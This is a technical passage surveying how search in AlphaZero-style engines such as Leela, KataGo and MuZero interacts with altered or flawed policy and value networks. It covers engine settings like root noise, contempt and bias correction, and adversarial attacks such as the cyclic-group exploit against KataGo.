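In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) ran an AlphaZero-style search using networks trained on human games for both the policy and the value at every node. For chess they used Maia networks, each trained on roughly 10 million games between players of similar rating. For Go they used a 20-block network trained on about 73,000 professional games. Every search had 50 playouts, and they varied the PUCT constant c.

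The table shows how often the program's top choice matched the human's move, and how the program scored in 1,000 games against the same network without search. The chess figures are for Maia1900, which imitates players rated 1900 to 1999.

| c | Chess: human moves matched | Chess: score against policy alone | Go: human moves matched | Go: score against policy alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 53.2% | | 57.8% | |
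| 10 | 53.6% | 72.2% | 58.1% | 73.2% |
| 5 | 54.0% | 79.5% | 58.3% | 80.5% |
| 2 | 54.3% | 88.0% | 58.5% | 87.6% |
| 1 | 53.8% | 92.2% | 58.1% | 94.6% |
| 0.5 | 52.4% | 94.4% | 57.1% | 96.4% |

Reducing c makes the program much stronger but hardly changes how often it matches human moves. At c = 0.5 the chess program is about 490 Elo stronger than its own policy and matches human moves only 0.8 percentage points less often. At every other setting it matches them more often than the policy does.

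The likely reason is that good players look ahead too. The best setting of c gained 1.1 points for Maia1900 but only 0.2 for Maia1100, the network for the weakest players. For Maia1900, the gain was also larger in slow games (2.2 points with 15 minutes per player and 15 seconds added per move) than in three-minute games (0.8 points). With Maia1100 and c = 0.5, the match rate fell by 3.7 points, presumably because the search avoided mistakes that weak players make.

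Because the prior's weight in the search is roughly c/√N, changing c at a fixed budget has partly the same effect as changing the budget. With 50 playouts, c = 0.5 gives the prior about the weight it has in Leela after 600 visits, and c = 10 gives it about the weight it has after one or two. If two moves have priors of 0.6 and 0.4, the second move's value must be higher by about 0.55 to overtake the first within 50 playouts at c = 10, but only by about 0.03 at c = 0.5. The match is only partial because the values at every setting come from 50 evaluations, while a real search of 600 nodes would provide more information about each move.

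The match rates measure agreement with people, not with the network's own first choice. A search can replace one human-looking move with another and leave the rate unchanged, so the small differences in the table don't mean that the search rarely changed the move. Some of the gain in strength arose because both programs drew their moves at random in these games, in proportion to the policy or the visit counts, and a search of 50 playouts gives few or no visits to the policy's unlikely moves. When Jacob and colleagues made both programs favour their top choices more strongly, the chess score at c = 10 dropped to 62.4%, while at c = 0.5 it stayed at about 95%.

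The networks of KataGo, a strong Go program trained by self-play, matched the professionals' moves between 35% and 43% of the time, depending on network size. Replacing a self-play network with a human-trained one therefore changes the match rate by about 15 percentage points, whereas changing c by a factor of 20 changes it by 1.4. At 50 playouts, the search preserves nearly all of the network's similarity to human play.

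A human-like policy might not survive as well with a self-play value head, because here both heads learned from the same games. If players of a certain rating usually fail to defend against some unsound attack, the attack will have a high prior, and the positions after it will have a high value because the attacker tends to win. This resembles the combined edits discussed earlier, where a shift in value removes the evidence against a shift in policy. Testing the human policy with a self-play value head would separate the two effects.

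The engine in these experiments also had its own rule for unvisited moves, which gave each one the plain average value of the moves already visited at that node and left out the parent's evaluation. A value edit confined to the root would have no effect in such an engine.

Fujita also varied c in self-play agents for Connect Four and Othello, and found no significant change in strength except at c = 0. Self-play trains the policy to copy the search, so in an unedited agent the prior and the values mostly favour the same moves, and c, which sets their relative weight, matters little. An edit to the policy alone would break that agreement and might make the agent sensitive to c.

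### Random damage and systematic distortion

For AlphaDDA, the program that lowers its strength to match weaker opponents, Fujita trained AlphaZero agents to play Connect Four, Othello and 6x6 Othello. These agents normally search with 200, 400 and 200 simulations per move, respectively. The three versions of AlphaDDA each use a different method to weaken their play when the network's recent evaluations show that they are winning.

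The simplest version leaves the network unchanged and reduces the number of search simulations. In Connect Four, the agent runs the full 200 simulations when its average value is below about 0.25, and only 7 when it is certain of winning. In one sample game, the reduced search made the agent miss that its opponent was about to complete a line of four.

The version with dropout disturbs the network itself by turning off random units in both output heads, apparently at every node of the search. The dropout rate rises so steeply with the value that it works almost like a switch. In Connect Four, dropout starts at a value of 0.2 and reaches its maximum of 95% just below 0.3. In Othello, it starts only at 0.9.

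Even so, this version almost always beat a player that moved at random. It won 100 of 100 games in Connect Four, 94 in 6x6 Othello and 99 in Othello. Its results against stronger opponents are less informative about the damage, because the program is seldom far ahead in those games and therefore often plays with an intact network. Fujita had also tuned the settings to make wins and losses as equal as possible.

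A separate, cleaner test used fixed dropout rates. The agents played 50 games against each of five opponents, and their Elo ratings fell as the dropout rate rose. The undamaged agents had ratings of about 1,970, and the random player had a rating of about 950. At a dropout rate of 95%, the damaged agents still had higher ratings than the random player in all three games tested.

We can't tell how much of that remaining strength came from the search. Some of it could come from whatever the damaged policy still gets right, since an undamaged agent limited to a single simulation was also stronger than the random player. Separating the two would require running the damaged network at several simulation budgets and damaging one head at a time, and the study included neither.

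Dropout should disrupt search less than a steering vector of similar size. Dropout normally picks new units for each call, so its errors in different positions should be largely independent, and averaging removes most of them. A fixed vector is more likely to cause errors that related positions share, which averaging does not remove.

The policy behaves similarly. Suppose random damage hides any given reply at one node in five. It then hides both of two particular replies in the same line only one time in 25, and the search can often find the same idea through another move order. If both replies are sacrifices, an edit against sacrifices hides both every time, which caused the delays of millions of visits in the earlier calculation.

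The third version of AlphaDDA leaves the network intact but distorts the search at every node. The search does not use the network's policy, and instead of averaging the values, it adds up penalties for missing the target values described earlier. These targets steer a winning program toward worse positions.

| Result of the third version in 100 games | Connect Four | 6x6 Othello | Othello |
|---|---|---|---|
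| Wins against AlphaZero | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wins against a search with 50 random playouts and no network | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Wins and losses against the random player | 46 and 49 | 40 and 44 | 43 and 38 |

With an intact network and hundreds of simulations, this version played roughly as well as a random player, and well below the level of the agents with 95% of their head units switched off. In one Othello game it was winning but gave its opponent a corner, and its average value fell from 0.83 to -0.61. It then played to recover. Fujita likewise attributes the poor results to the program choosing moves to weaken its position while it is ahead, which leaves it too late to recover by the endgame.

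The comparison is limited because the third version loses the policy as well as the ordinary values, and its new target is far more extreme than a typical value edit. But the contrast fits the calculations on averaging, since every evaluation in this version pointed towards the same wrong goal. Only the final results of games could have corrected that, and it didn't choose wins even when its search found them.

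### Flaws that a search can hide

Policy and value can contradict each other without any edit. AlphaZero's training penalises errors in each separately and does not force them to agree. Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023), in *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, looked for such contradictions in agents for Tic-Tac-Toe, 4x4 Tic-Tac-Toe and Connect Four. In training, the agents used 25 simulations per move, or 50 in Connect Four. All three games are solved, so the value head's output can be compared with the true result.

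Grupen and colleagues checked every legal position in Tic-Tac-Toe. From their figures, the squared error of the value was above 3 in about 4% of positions, meaning the value head was almost certain of a loss in a won position, or the reverse. In some of these positions, the policy still picked the winning move. The agent also played as well as a perfect opponent, and the researchers conclude that search masks the errors.

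For the two larger games, the agent played 100,000 games against itself, always choosing the move it rated worst. The endgame positions with a squared value error above 1 were kept, 10,241 from 4x4 Tic-Tac-Toe and 52,768 from Connect Four.

The paper measures the disagreement between policy and value as a KL divergence, rather than by counting contradictions. It turns the values of the positions after each move into probabilities, in proportion to the exponential of the value, and compares the program's move probabilities with these. As a remedy, the program sometimes plays a move during training that is drawn from the value-based probabilities instead of the search result, so it learns from positions that the value head rates highly. For every position, it also learns from the rotated, mirrored or colour-swapped copy whose value differs most from the original's.

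| Measure | Ordinary AlphaZero | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Value generalisation error, Tic-Tac-Toe | 1.44 | 0.64 |
| Value error in the selected positions, 4x4 Tic-Tac-Toe | 2.63 | 1.20 |
| Value error in the selected positions, Connect Four | 2.36 | 1.29 |
| Misalignment in the selected positions, 4x4 Tic-Tac-Toe | 1.41 | 0.33 |
| Misalignment in the selected positions, Connect Four | 0.98 | 0.43 |

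The largest reduction in misalignment is 76%, in 4x4 Tic-Tac-Toe, and the value generalisation error falls by more than half. These results probably overstate the remedy's benefit somewhat, because the positions were chosen for being ones that ordinary AlphaZero misjudges. However, the search for bad positions found more than 10,000 in each of three separately trained 4x4 Tic-Tac-Toe agents, so the problem isn't specific to one training run.

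The misalignment score is harder to interpret. Because values lie between -1 and 1, the value-based probabilities can't favour one move over another by more than a factor of about 7.4. If one of five moves wins and the others lose, a perfect value head gives the winning move a probability of only 65%. A program that always plays that move would then have a misalignment of 0.43, even though both outputs are correct. The remedied programs are already at about that level. An agent trained from random starting positions made almost no large value errors and still had a higher misalignment than the ordinary one. The measure also takes the program's move probabilities from its visit counts, so some of the misalignment may come from the search correcting a bad value.

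Grupen and colleagues report no results for the agents without search, so it is unclear how much the search masks the agents' value errors. These errors are largest in positions that the agents rarely or never visited in training. Two good players may never reach those positions, in which case the agent would draw with or without search. A search of 25 simulations in Tic-Tac-Toe also reaches finished games very quickly, so it has many more exact scores to use than a chess program does.

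Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, compared the same network with and without search. Their agent plays Hex on a 9x9 board, where each player tries to connect two opposite edges with a chain of pieces. At 21 points during training, they tested it on nine patterns that Hex players learn. One is the bridge, in which two pieces share two empty cells, so that if the opponent takes one, the owner can take the other and complete the connection. They built 100 boards for each pattern. On the boards for useful patterns, the agent had to use the pattern correctly or lose.

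The program with search began to pass these tests earlier in training than the policy alone did, so during that period the search was overriding the policy. By the end of training, the program could use all of the helpful patterns. An immature policy is a natural example of a policy with bad priors, although nobody edited this one, and the search corrected it in positions where the wrong move loses quickly. The same checkpoint supplied the value, so the correction also required either a good enough value head or a position close enough to the end of the game.

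One flaw remained in the fully trained program even with search. In Hex, some empty cells are dead, which means they can't affect the result whoever fills them, and the program still filled such cells in 25% of the tests. Lovering and colleagues suggest that it has no reason to avoid a wasted move that doesn't change the outcome. The visit-share formula predicts this, because the prior decides between moves of equal value at any search budget. An observer would easily notice an edit that made a program waste moves in decided positions, but search might never correct it.

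They also trained simple classifiers to detect the patterns from each layer's activations. Patterns that could win at once were easiest to detect in the last layers, and those that mattered later in the game in the middle layers. If edits to these layers have corresponding effects, a vector added near the output would mainly disturb short-term tactics, which a search corrects most easily, while one added in the middle layers could disturb long-term plans whose consequences lie beyond the search. This is a guess, since the study didn't alter any activations.

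### Searching in unfamiliar territory

Those errors in rarely visited positions also matter for edits that leave the value head unchanged. The calculations for a root-only policy edit assumed that the values below each move stay as reliable as before. But the value head was trained on positions from games guided by the original policy. An edit that favours moves the original policy would almost never play sends the search into positions that were rare in that training. The value head's errors could be larger there, and if they make the favoured move look better than it is, the search will take longer to abandon it.

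The problem should be worse in MuZero, whose search has no access to the game's rules. MuZero encodes the current position as a hidden state and uses a learned function to predict the next hidden state and the reward for each move. In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) tested how accurate these predictions are. They trained 30 agents each for Cart Pole, which involves balancing a pole on a cart, and Lunar Lander, and 20 for the Atari game Breakout. For a given way of playing, they compared the rewards the model predicted over a number of steps with those the true environment gave.

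MuZero's learned model was generally not accurate enough to evaluate other policies, and its errors grew as these policies differed more from the ones that had produced the training data. He et al. then replaced MuZero's prior with a uniform one and searched with either the learned model or the true environment. This changes only the policy, presumably throughout the tree, since MuZero uses the prior at all nodes. They conclude that the trained prior partly protects MuZero from its model's errors by steering the search towards moves where the predictions are more accurate.

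A prior in MuZero therefore saves time, as in AlphaZero, and also keeps the search in the region where its evaluations are reliable. If an edit weakens the second function, a larger budget may not help, because the additional simulations use the same inaccurate model. In chess, AlphaZero and Leela instead follow the actual rules, so at least the positions and finished games in the tree are correct.

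How much a search could correct also depends on the task. The original MuZero paper, *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), tested single networks at different search budgets, including one trained on Ms. Pac-Man with 50 simulations per move and another trained on Go with 800. Longer searches improved play much more in Go than in Ms. Pac-Man, although search in Ms. Pac-Man still played consistently better than the policy alone throughout training. He et al. also found that search substantially improved on the policy in all three of their tasks.

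*On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) found less benefit from search during play. According to a summary by He and colleagues, search mainly helped during training, by producing more informative games and better targets for the policy. After training, it did not significantly improve on the policy in most tasks, even with large search budgets. One explanation they offer is that the policy was already optimal.

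An agent that gains nothing from 100 simulations before its policy is edited may gain a great deal from them afterward, because a search that chooses the same move as a good policy might choose differently from a bad one. The agent may also still gain nothing, if the edited policy leads the search to states where the model fails. Running the original and edited policies at the same series of simulation budgets would distinguish these possibilities, as it did for Leela.

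MuZero's design also makes root-only edits harder to distinguish from every-node edits. In AlphaZero, the network evaluates each position from the board, so a steering vector added only at the root is absent at the next node. MuZero uses a learned function to compute each hidden state from the previous one, so a vector added to the root's hidden state alters the starting point for every later state in the tree. Its effects may persist, fade or grow as the function is applied repeatedly. Only an edit inside the policy or value head, after the hidden state has been computed, would stay at the root.

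## Engine settings that act as edits at the root or throughout the tree

Researchers have rarely edited a network in the middle of a search, but Leela and KataGo have settings with much the same effect. These settings change the priors or values the search uses, some only at the root and others at every node. The developers chose most of them to strengthen the engines or improve training, and they seldom publish trials of a single setting. But many of the formulas and constants are public, so we can calculate how the settings affect a search.

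### Noise at the root

If the search never visits a good move because its prior is tiny, training on the visit counts can't correct that prior. In self-play, AlphaZero-style programs therefore mix random noise into the root's priors. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, gives KataGo's formula as

P(a) = 0.75 · P_network(a) + 0.25 · η(a)

The numbers η(a) come from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces random shares that add up to one. The smaller its parameter α, the more the noise concentrates on a few moves. KataGo divides 10.83 by the number of legal moves to get α, which gives 0.36 in a chess position with 30 legal moves. *Hyperparameter Choice as Search Bias* describes α as a setting that trades depth of search against width, and cites evidence that the best trade-off differs between games.

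Suppose one of 30 legal moves is a queen sacrifice with a prior of 0.01. In about half of searches, the noise lowers this prior slightly, but never below 0.0075. In about one search in 50, the sacrifice gets at least a fifth of the noise, and its prior rises to 0.0575 or more. With Leela's c and a gap of 0.3, the first-visit formula then gives 9 visits instead of 296. Leela's training games used milder noise, with a weight of 0.1 and an α of 0.12, which would raise the prior that far in about one search in 150.

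The Dirichlet noise at the root differs from search to search, whereas a steering vector would push the same kinds of moves up or down every time. Even in training, KataGo turns the noise off in the fast searches it uses to choose about three quarters of its moves.

*Policy improvement by planning with Gumbel* argues that a search with noisy priors may not improve on the original policy. The risk is greatest with few simulations, because the noise may direct them to a poor move and leave none for a good one.

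### Forced playouts and target pruning

Noise often brings a move only one visit. Wu noticed in informal tests that the network's first evaluation of a good noise move could be negative, and the search would then abandon it. KataGo therefore guarantees every root move that has been tried a minimum number of visits (playouts, in Wu's terms):

n_forced = √(2 · P(a) · N)

In the example, the sacrifice has a noisy prior of 0.0575, and the search runs for 800 visits. The network scores the position after the sacrifice at -0.7, while the leading move has a value of +0.2. With KataGo's c of 1.1, PUCT would never return to the sacrifice in this search after the first visit. Forced visits guarantee it 10, which may be enough to find why the sacrifice works. Wu reports that forced visits rarely take up more than a few percent of the search.

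Most moves boosted by noise are bad, and these extra visits would train the policy to play them. If the sacrifice's value is still -0.7 after all ten visits, the raw visit counts give it 1.25% of the training target, more than its original prior. KataGo corrects the target by subtracting up to n_forced visits from each move except the most visited one. It stops before the move's PUCT score, calculated with its final value, would reach that of the most visited move. It then removes any move with only one visit left. The sacrifice therefore drops from ten visits to one and then to zero. If the search had found that the sacrifice wins and visited it most, the sacrifice would have kept all its visits.

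Wu tested the two methods together by training a network without them. After the same amount of computation, about two days of training, that network reached 1,276 Elo, against 1,329 for the full version. It also needed roughly 1.25 times as much self-play to reach a given strength. The comparison measures the benefit to training, not how much a single search gains or loses from the noise.

A harmful root-only edit applied during self-play would distort the visit counts, and further training would carry that distortion into the network. KataGo's pruning would remove some of the extra visits, but it removes at most n_forced visits per move, so a strongly favoured move would keep most of its visits.

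### Policy temperature

A policy temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. Values above 1 flatten the policy without changing the order of the moves. The policy temperature affects which moves the search examines. *Announcing AlphaZero.jl*, a forum post about another implementation, distinguishes it from the move-selection temperature, which an engine applies to the visit counts after the search to vary its play.

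In training, KataGo uses a temperature of 1.03 at the root, an idea taken from the Go program SAI to make the policy converge more stably. Applying it once changes probabilities of 90% and 10% to 89.4% and 10.6%. The flattening accumulates if the network learns the flatter policy and the program flattens it again. After 24 such rounds, the 90% would fall to 75% if the two moves had equal values and the visits followed the priors exactly. When one move is better, the search gives it extra visits each round, which counteracts the flattening.

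Leela applies its temperature of 1.36 to every position the network evaluates, which weakens any policy edit before it reaches the search. An edit that multiplies the odds between two moves by 10 in the network's output multiplies them by only 5.4 in the search. Sandmann and colleagues analysed the policy network without this temperature, so the probability shifts they report are somewhat larger than those a search would receive.

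The flattening matters most when an edit hides several replies in a row. If an edit lowers the network's output for a reply to 0.01 and one other reply has nearly all the remaining probability, Leela's temperature raises the first reply's prior to 0.033. For the two hidden sacrifices discussed earlier, that would reduce the simple estimate from 26 million visits to about 20,000. However, the search also spends more visits on moves to which the network correctly gave low probabilities.

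### Different settings for the root and the tree

KataGo's example configuration, *gtp_example.cfg*, gives some settings one value at the root and another in the rest of the tree. For example, the reduction in first-play urgency is at most 0.1 at the root and at most 0.2 elsewhere. Suppose the leading move's value equals the position's average, c is 1, and another move has a prior of 0.01. Under the simple first-visit formula, that move gets its first visit after about 100 visits at the root, compared with 400 deeper in the tree. The lower root setting therefore lets KataGo check more alternatives for its current move without widening the search at every later position.

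KataGo also has an "optimistic" policy, with a weight of 0.2 at the root and 1.0 in the rest of the tree. If, as the name suggests, this policy favours moves that might turn out surprisingly well, it should help the search find replies that the ordinary policy underrates. The high weight inside the tree would be especially useful when a line contains several such replies, because the delays in finding them multiply.

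We can't tell from these values whether an edit is safer at the root or in the tree. The developers tuned them for strength alongside many other parameters, and a good value for one may depend on the others. Isolating the effect of where the edit is applied would require playing four versions against each other at several search budgets: one without the optimistic policy, and others with it only at the root, only below the root, and everywhere. Such matched trials are rare, although the separate settings would make this one easy to run.

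Another setting adds a half-point score bonus at the root for sensible behaviour at the end of the game, such as not playing pointless moves in one's own territory. A similar bonus on root moves could have kept the Hex program from filling dead cells.

Small value penalties can also change the choice of opening. KataGo can record its earlier games and subtract a fixed amount from a move's value for each time it played that move in the same local pattern. According to the comments in the configuration file, 0.004 per match is fairly large and could produce strange or bad early moves if many games begin alike. With the suggested decay, the record covers about 40 games, so a move played once in every game would lose about 0.16, or eight percentage points of expected score.

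### Contempt

Leela's first contempt setting, added in 2020, was a draw score that gave draws a value other than zero. Leela Chess Zero's *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation* (2023) reports that it had little effect on which openings the engine chose. One likely reason is that the main openings have similar draw rates, so a penalty on draws lowers all their values by nearly the same amount. For two openings with draw rates of 58% and 56%, a draw score of -0.5 changes the difference in value by only 0.01.

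The version introduced in 2023 instead transforms the value head's probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss. Leela Chess Zero's *Releases* calls this an Elo-based transformation. The user enters a rating for the players' general accuracy and a rating difference, called the contempt. Another setting determines which side counts as the stronger player, so that the edit favours the same player at every node.

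A simple model shows how such a transformation can work. Suppose the rest of the game adds up to a final score with centre μ and spread s. White wins if the score ends above 1 and loses if it ends below -1. With the logistic function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(-x)), the probabilities are

win = σ((μ - 1) / s), loss = σ((-μ - 1) / s)

At μ = 1, White wins half the time, which matches the scale of the engine's current evaluations. The network's win and loss probabilities determine μ and s for each position. If both players' mistakes accumulate move by move, s² grows with the amount of difficult play left, and so does the stronger player's expected gain. Contempt can then add k · s² to μ, where k depends on the rating difference. The table shows the effect of k = 0.2 in three balanced positions.

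| Draw probability | White's win probability before and after | White's loss probability before and after | Gain in value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 1.0%, 1.0% | 1.0%, 1.0% | 0.001 |
| 58% | 21.0%, 23.6% | 21.0%, 18.6% | 0.050 |
| 40% | 30.0%, 35.2% | 30.0%, 25.3% | 0.099 |

A fixed bonus for White would not change the order of these positions, but in this model White would choose the third position over the second even if the third was worse by nearly 0.05 before the edit. Halving the spread in the second position, as a higher accuracy setting might do, reduces the gain from 0.050 to 0.009. Leela Chess Zero's *GM Matthew Sadler on WDL contempt* (2024) likewise states that a given contempt has less effect at a higher accuracy rating.

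Contempt leaves the policy unchanged, and the developers recommend at least 10,000 nodes for the intended result. The overtaking formula suggests that this is because small value differences need many visits to overcome the policy's preference. If the policy gives a quiet move 0.95 and a sharper one 0.05, the sharper move's value must be more than 0.1 higher for it to overtake the quiet move within 800 visits. By 10,000 visits, with Leela's growing c, a difference of about 0.05 is enough. The search therefore amplifies contempt as visits increase to 10,000, much as it would amplify other value edits that distinguish between root moves.

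Little evidence has been published on how these settings affect results. The 2023 announcement mentions reasonable play in tests after Leela gave up as much as a rook and a knight, but it gives no draw rates or Elo changes. *Using LC0's WDL to Analyze Games* applies the settings to a single game. An accuracy rating of 2800 lowered the predicted draw rate, and a contempt of 100 for Black raised Black's winning chances, while the overall course of the evaluation stayed about the same. Neither source measures how many extra wins contempt brings or how much it worsens results against an equal opponent.

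KataGo's counterpart changes KataGo's evaluations according to how much stronger or weaker the engine assumes it is than its opponent. In handicap games, KataGo adjusts this assumption automatically, which greatly improves its play, according to the comments in its configuration. By default, the adjustment is off during game analysis because it would bias the evaluations users see.

### Treating the opponent's moves differently

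Leela's contempt setting changes the values, but the search can still find strong replies for an opponent assumed to be weak. A modified search called search-contempt addresses this with a different rule at the opponent's nodes. According to the project's description on Ecosyste.ms, after a set number of visits for the opponent, the search freezes the proportions in which it tries the opponent's replies.

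For example, suppose the opponent has two moves, a refutation with a prior of 0.2 and a plausible mistake with a prior of 0.8, and the refutation is better for the opponent by 0.4. With c = 1.745, the visit-share formula gives the mistake 31% of the visits after 100 visits and 3.5% after 10,000. If the proportions freeze at 100 visits, the mistake still gets 31% of the visits however long the search continues, so the program keeps considering lines that rely on a mistake that a longer search would otherwise rule out.

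The project developed search-contempt for odds games, in which Leela starts without some of its pieces. More nodes didn't always help ordinary search in these games, and the description gives limits of about 1,000 nodes when Leela starts without a queen, 10,000 without a rook and 20,000 without a knight. This is probably because a stronger imagined opponent makes every risky line look bad, even though Leela needs such lines to recover from the missing material. According to the description, search-contempt keeps getting stronger with more nodes as long as the freezing limit stays fixed.

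KataGo can use a second network for human-like moves. According to KataGo's *Extra Networks*, this network was trained on games by players of all ranks and from different periods to predict the moves of a chosen kind of player. Users normally load it alongside the standard network, according to the release notes for KataGo 1.15.0, so a search can consider human-looking moves and still use the standard network's evaluations. Jacob and colleagues did not test that combination. When the developers released the human network in 2024, they had not yet experimented with it much.

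The notes for KataGo 1.15.3 name a setting that applies only at the root, humanSLRootExploreProbWeightless, and also mention exploration with the human policy at other nodes. The setting's name refers to weightless visits, which apparently let KataGo examine a move without counting the visits in that move's favor. A bug fixed in that release fits this reading, since KataGo could fail to return a legal move when a small search consisted mostly of weightless visits.

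Whether such visits have weight matters a good deal at the opponent's nodes. Suppose a fifth of the visits there follow the human policy, which gives a certain mistake a probability of 30%, and the mistake lowers the opponent's value by 0.5. With ordinary visits, 6% of the average comes from the mistake, which raises the line's value for KataGo by 0.03. That could be enough to make KataGo set a trap in a quiet position. With weightless visits, KataGo still examines the mistake, but the mistake doesn't affect the average. Ordinary human visits at KataGo's own nodes would lower the line's value for KataGo, because the average would include human mistakes by KataGo later in the line.

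The human policy is also less reliable for strong players. The developers expect it to predict top players' moves less well because, they say, its output is like a player's first instinct, before any reading ahead. Jacob and colleagues' results for stronger and weaker chess players are consistent with this.

### Correcting the value during the search

KataGo also has a setting, subtree value bias correction, that reduces value errors during the search. It groups positions by a local pattern on the board and compares the network's first evaluation v of each position with the average q of the evaluations below it. If v is usually higher than q for some pattern, the network probably overrates that pattern, and the search lowers its evaluation of other positions that contain it.

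KataGo's configuration gives the correction a factor of 0.45 and weights the evidence with an exponent of 0.85. In outline, the calculation is

bias = Σ n^0.85 · (v - q) / Σ n^0.85

corrected value = v - 0.45 · bias

where the sums run over the positions in the group and n is the number of evaluations below each one. Suppose the search has found one position overrated by 0.2 after 100 evaluations and another overrated by 0.1 after 10. The estimated bias is 0.19, so a new position with the same pattern and a network value of +0.25 enters the search at about +0.17.

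The forum post *KataGo v1.7.0 is released* puts the gain at perhaps 20 to 60 Elo across many networks and configurations. The release notes for KataGo 1.8.0 estimate 20 to 50 Elo for searches with a few thousand playouts, equivalent to scoring 53% to 57% against the uncorrected version. KataGo's developer added that this partly contradicted his earlier opinion about using simple heuristics alongside a neural network. These gains come from correcting errors that arose in training, and nobody appears to have tested the method on a deliberately edited value head.

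How much of an edit's error the correction would remove depends on how far the error persists down the tree. If an edit overrates a pattern by 0.2 and the error disappears in the positions that follow, v and q differ by the full 0.2, and the correction removes 45% of the error from the next similar position. If half the error persists, the correction removes only about 22%. If the edit overrates every later position by the same amount, v and q agree, and the correction removes nothing.

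A policy edit that hides the refutation of an attack would delay the correction in the same way, because q stays too high until the search finds the refutation. Once the search has found it in one position, though, the correction can lower the values of similar attacks elsewhere before the search refutes them.

The grouping has to be specific enough that each group contains only similar errors. According to the notes for KataGo 1.16.4, the program no longer applies the correction after a pass, because a pass has no local pattern to distinguish one position from another.

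## Opponents who exploit evaluation errors that search does not remove

Some errors persist for many moves, so KataGo's bias correction does little against them. An opponent who knows of one can use it to beat a program that normally plays far better than any human. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022) trained such an opponent and tested it against KataGo at budgets from one visit per move to ten million. The largest budget was far above the 2,048 nodes used in the Leela experiments.

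These errors are only a stand-in for a value edit applied at every node. They arose in training, are far larger than the value shifts in the earlier calculations, and also affect the policy. They resemble such an edit because the same network, with the same distortion, evaluates every position in the tree.

### The cyclic attack

In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by filling all the empty points next to it. Wang and colleagues attacked the strongest KataGo network of mid-2022, b40c256-s11840935168. The network badly misjudges cyclic groups, which are chains of stones that form a closed loop. The attacker sets up a small group for KataGo to surround, slowly encircles the resulting loop, and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its winning chances at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. Even someone who had played Go for only a few months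 might find the moves that save the group.

Wu, KataGo's developer, suspects that the network passes information about liberties along the chain and counts the same liberties again each time around the loop. In test positions, breaking the loop by changing the colour of a single stone dramatically changed the network's evaluation, though the best moves and the safety of every group stayed the same. The error therefore behaves much like a value edit tied to one feature, the loop.

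The attacker is an AlphaZero-style program trained on games against a fixed copy of KataGo, with about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. It searches 600 visits per move and uses KataGo's policy to predict KataGo's replies. It loses to human amateurs, so its wins against KataGo don't come from general skill at Go.

| KataGo's visits per move | 1 | 4,096 | 1 million | 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
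| Attacker's win rate | 100% | 97.3% | 82% | 72% |
| Games | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50 | 50 |

The 100% at one visit shows that the policy has the same error as the value head, so the error is more like a trunk edit than a pure value edit. The last two columns come from few games, and a result of 72% over 50 games is compatible with a true rate from about 58% to 84%. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

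The attacker's falling win rate also overstates how much the search corrects. At one million visits the attacker lost nine of 50 games, but a Go expert found that in five of those nine it had reached a winning position and then made a mistake. KataGo had therefore got into a lost position in at least 46 games. The attacker made these mistakes because its search modelled KataGo as replying without searching. When the attacker's search also simulated some of KataGo's search, it found the right move in all five positions.

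Wang and colleagues report that Timbers and colleagues ran a similar attack on a replica of AlphaZero. It won 90% of games against the policy network alone and 65% when the replica searched with 800 visits.

### Why more search helps but does not cure

To separate KataGo's judgement from the attacker's mistakes, the Go expert chose positions where KataGo had its last chance to win in games it went on to lose. Wang and colleagues then gave KataGo larger search budgets in these positions. The second row of the table covers six more positions in which the deciding mistake came only three moves before the capture.

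| Visits | 1,600 | 5,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 | 250,000 | 500,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right move found, first set (of 10) | 0 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 8 |
| Right move found, three moves before capture (of 6) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 5 |

The zeros at 1,600 visits are a result of selecting games that KataGo had lost with that many visits. The last of the six positions needed between 1 million and 2.5 million visits. Decisions improve slowly with more search, unlike in lookahead pathology, where they get worse.

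A simple calculation suggests why search does not remove these errors. Suppose KataGo is Black, and a careless move M lets White capture the group with four accurate moves. The network scores every position between M and the capture at about +0.98 for Black. White's accurate moves therefore look no better than the others, and the search divides its visits in proportion to the priors. If each accurate move has a prior of 0.1, about one visit in 10,000 below M reaches the capture, even if Black's replies are forced. If the capture takes six accurate moves, about one visit in a million reaches it.

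After finding the capture once, the search tries Black's other replies in the same line, and the network scores the resulting positions at +0.98 too. Black's estimated value stays high until the search has refuted the plausible replies one by one. The search does not have to reach the end of the game to do this, because the network evaluates the position well once the captured stones are removed.

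An earlier attack by Wang and colleagues shows how quickly search corrects an equally large error when an exact score is only a few plies away. The attacker got KataGo to pass while KataGo's value head put its winning chance above 99.5%. The attacker then passed too and won under the scoring rules for computer Go. Because two passes end the game, the search reaches an exact loss two plies below the root. The attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search and 15% against 8 visits, and could no longer win against 32. Even when it simulated KataGo's search correctly, its win rate fell from 88% at 8 visits to 8% at 16.

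The cyclic attacker learned to delay the capture until it lay beyond its opponent's search. Early in training, its traps closed within a move or two, and it struggled against any opponent that searched. The deciding mistake came on average 6.4 moves before the capture in a sample of 25 wins by an early version, and 8.4 moves before it in 25 wins by the final version against an opponent using ten million visits. Wang and colleagues also gave KataGo a billion visits on each of five positions from games it had lost at one million visits, and it still chose a losing move in all five.

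### A few irrelevant stones

A second kind of error disappears much sooner. In *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) took positions from 19 self-play games of AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, and added one or two stones inside territory that one player already controlled, so that they made no difference to who was winning. KataGo, using 800 simulations and given the best move from the original position as a hint, checked that the winning chances had stayed about the same.

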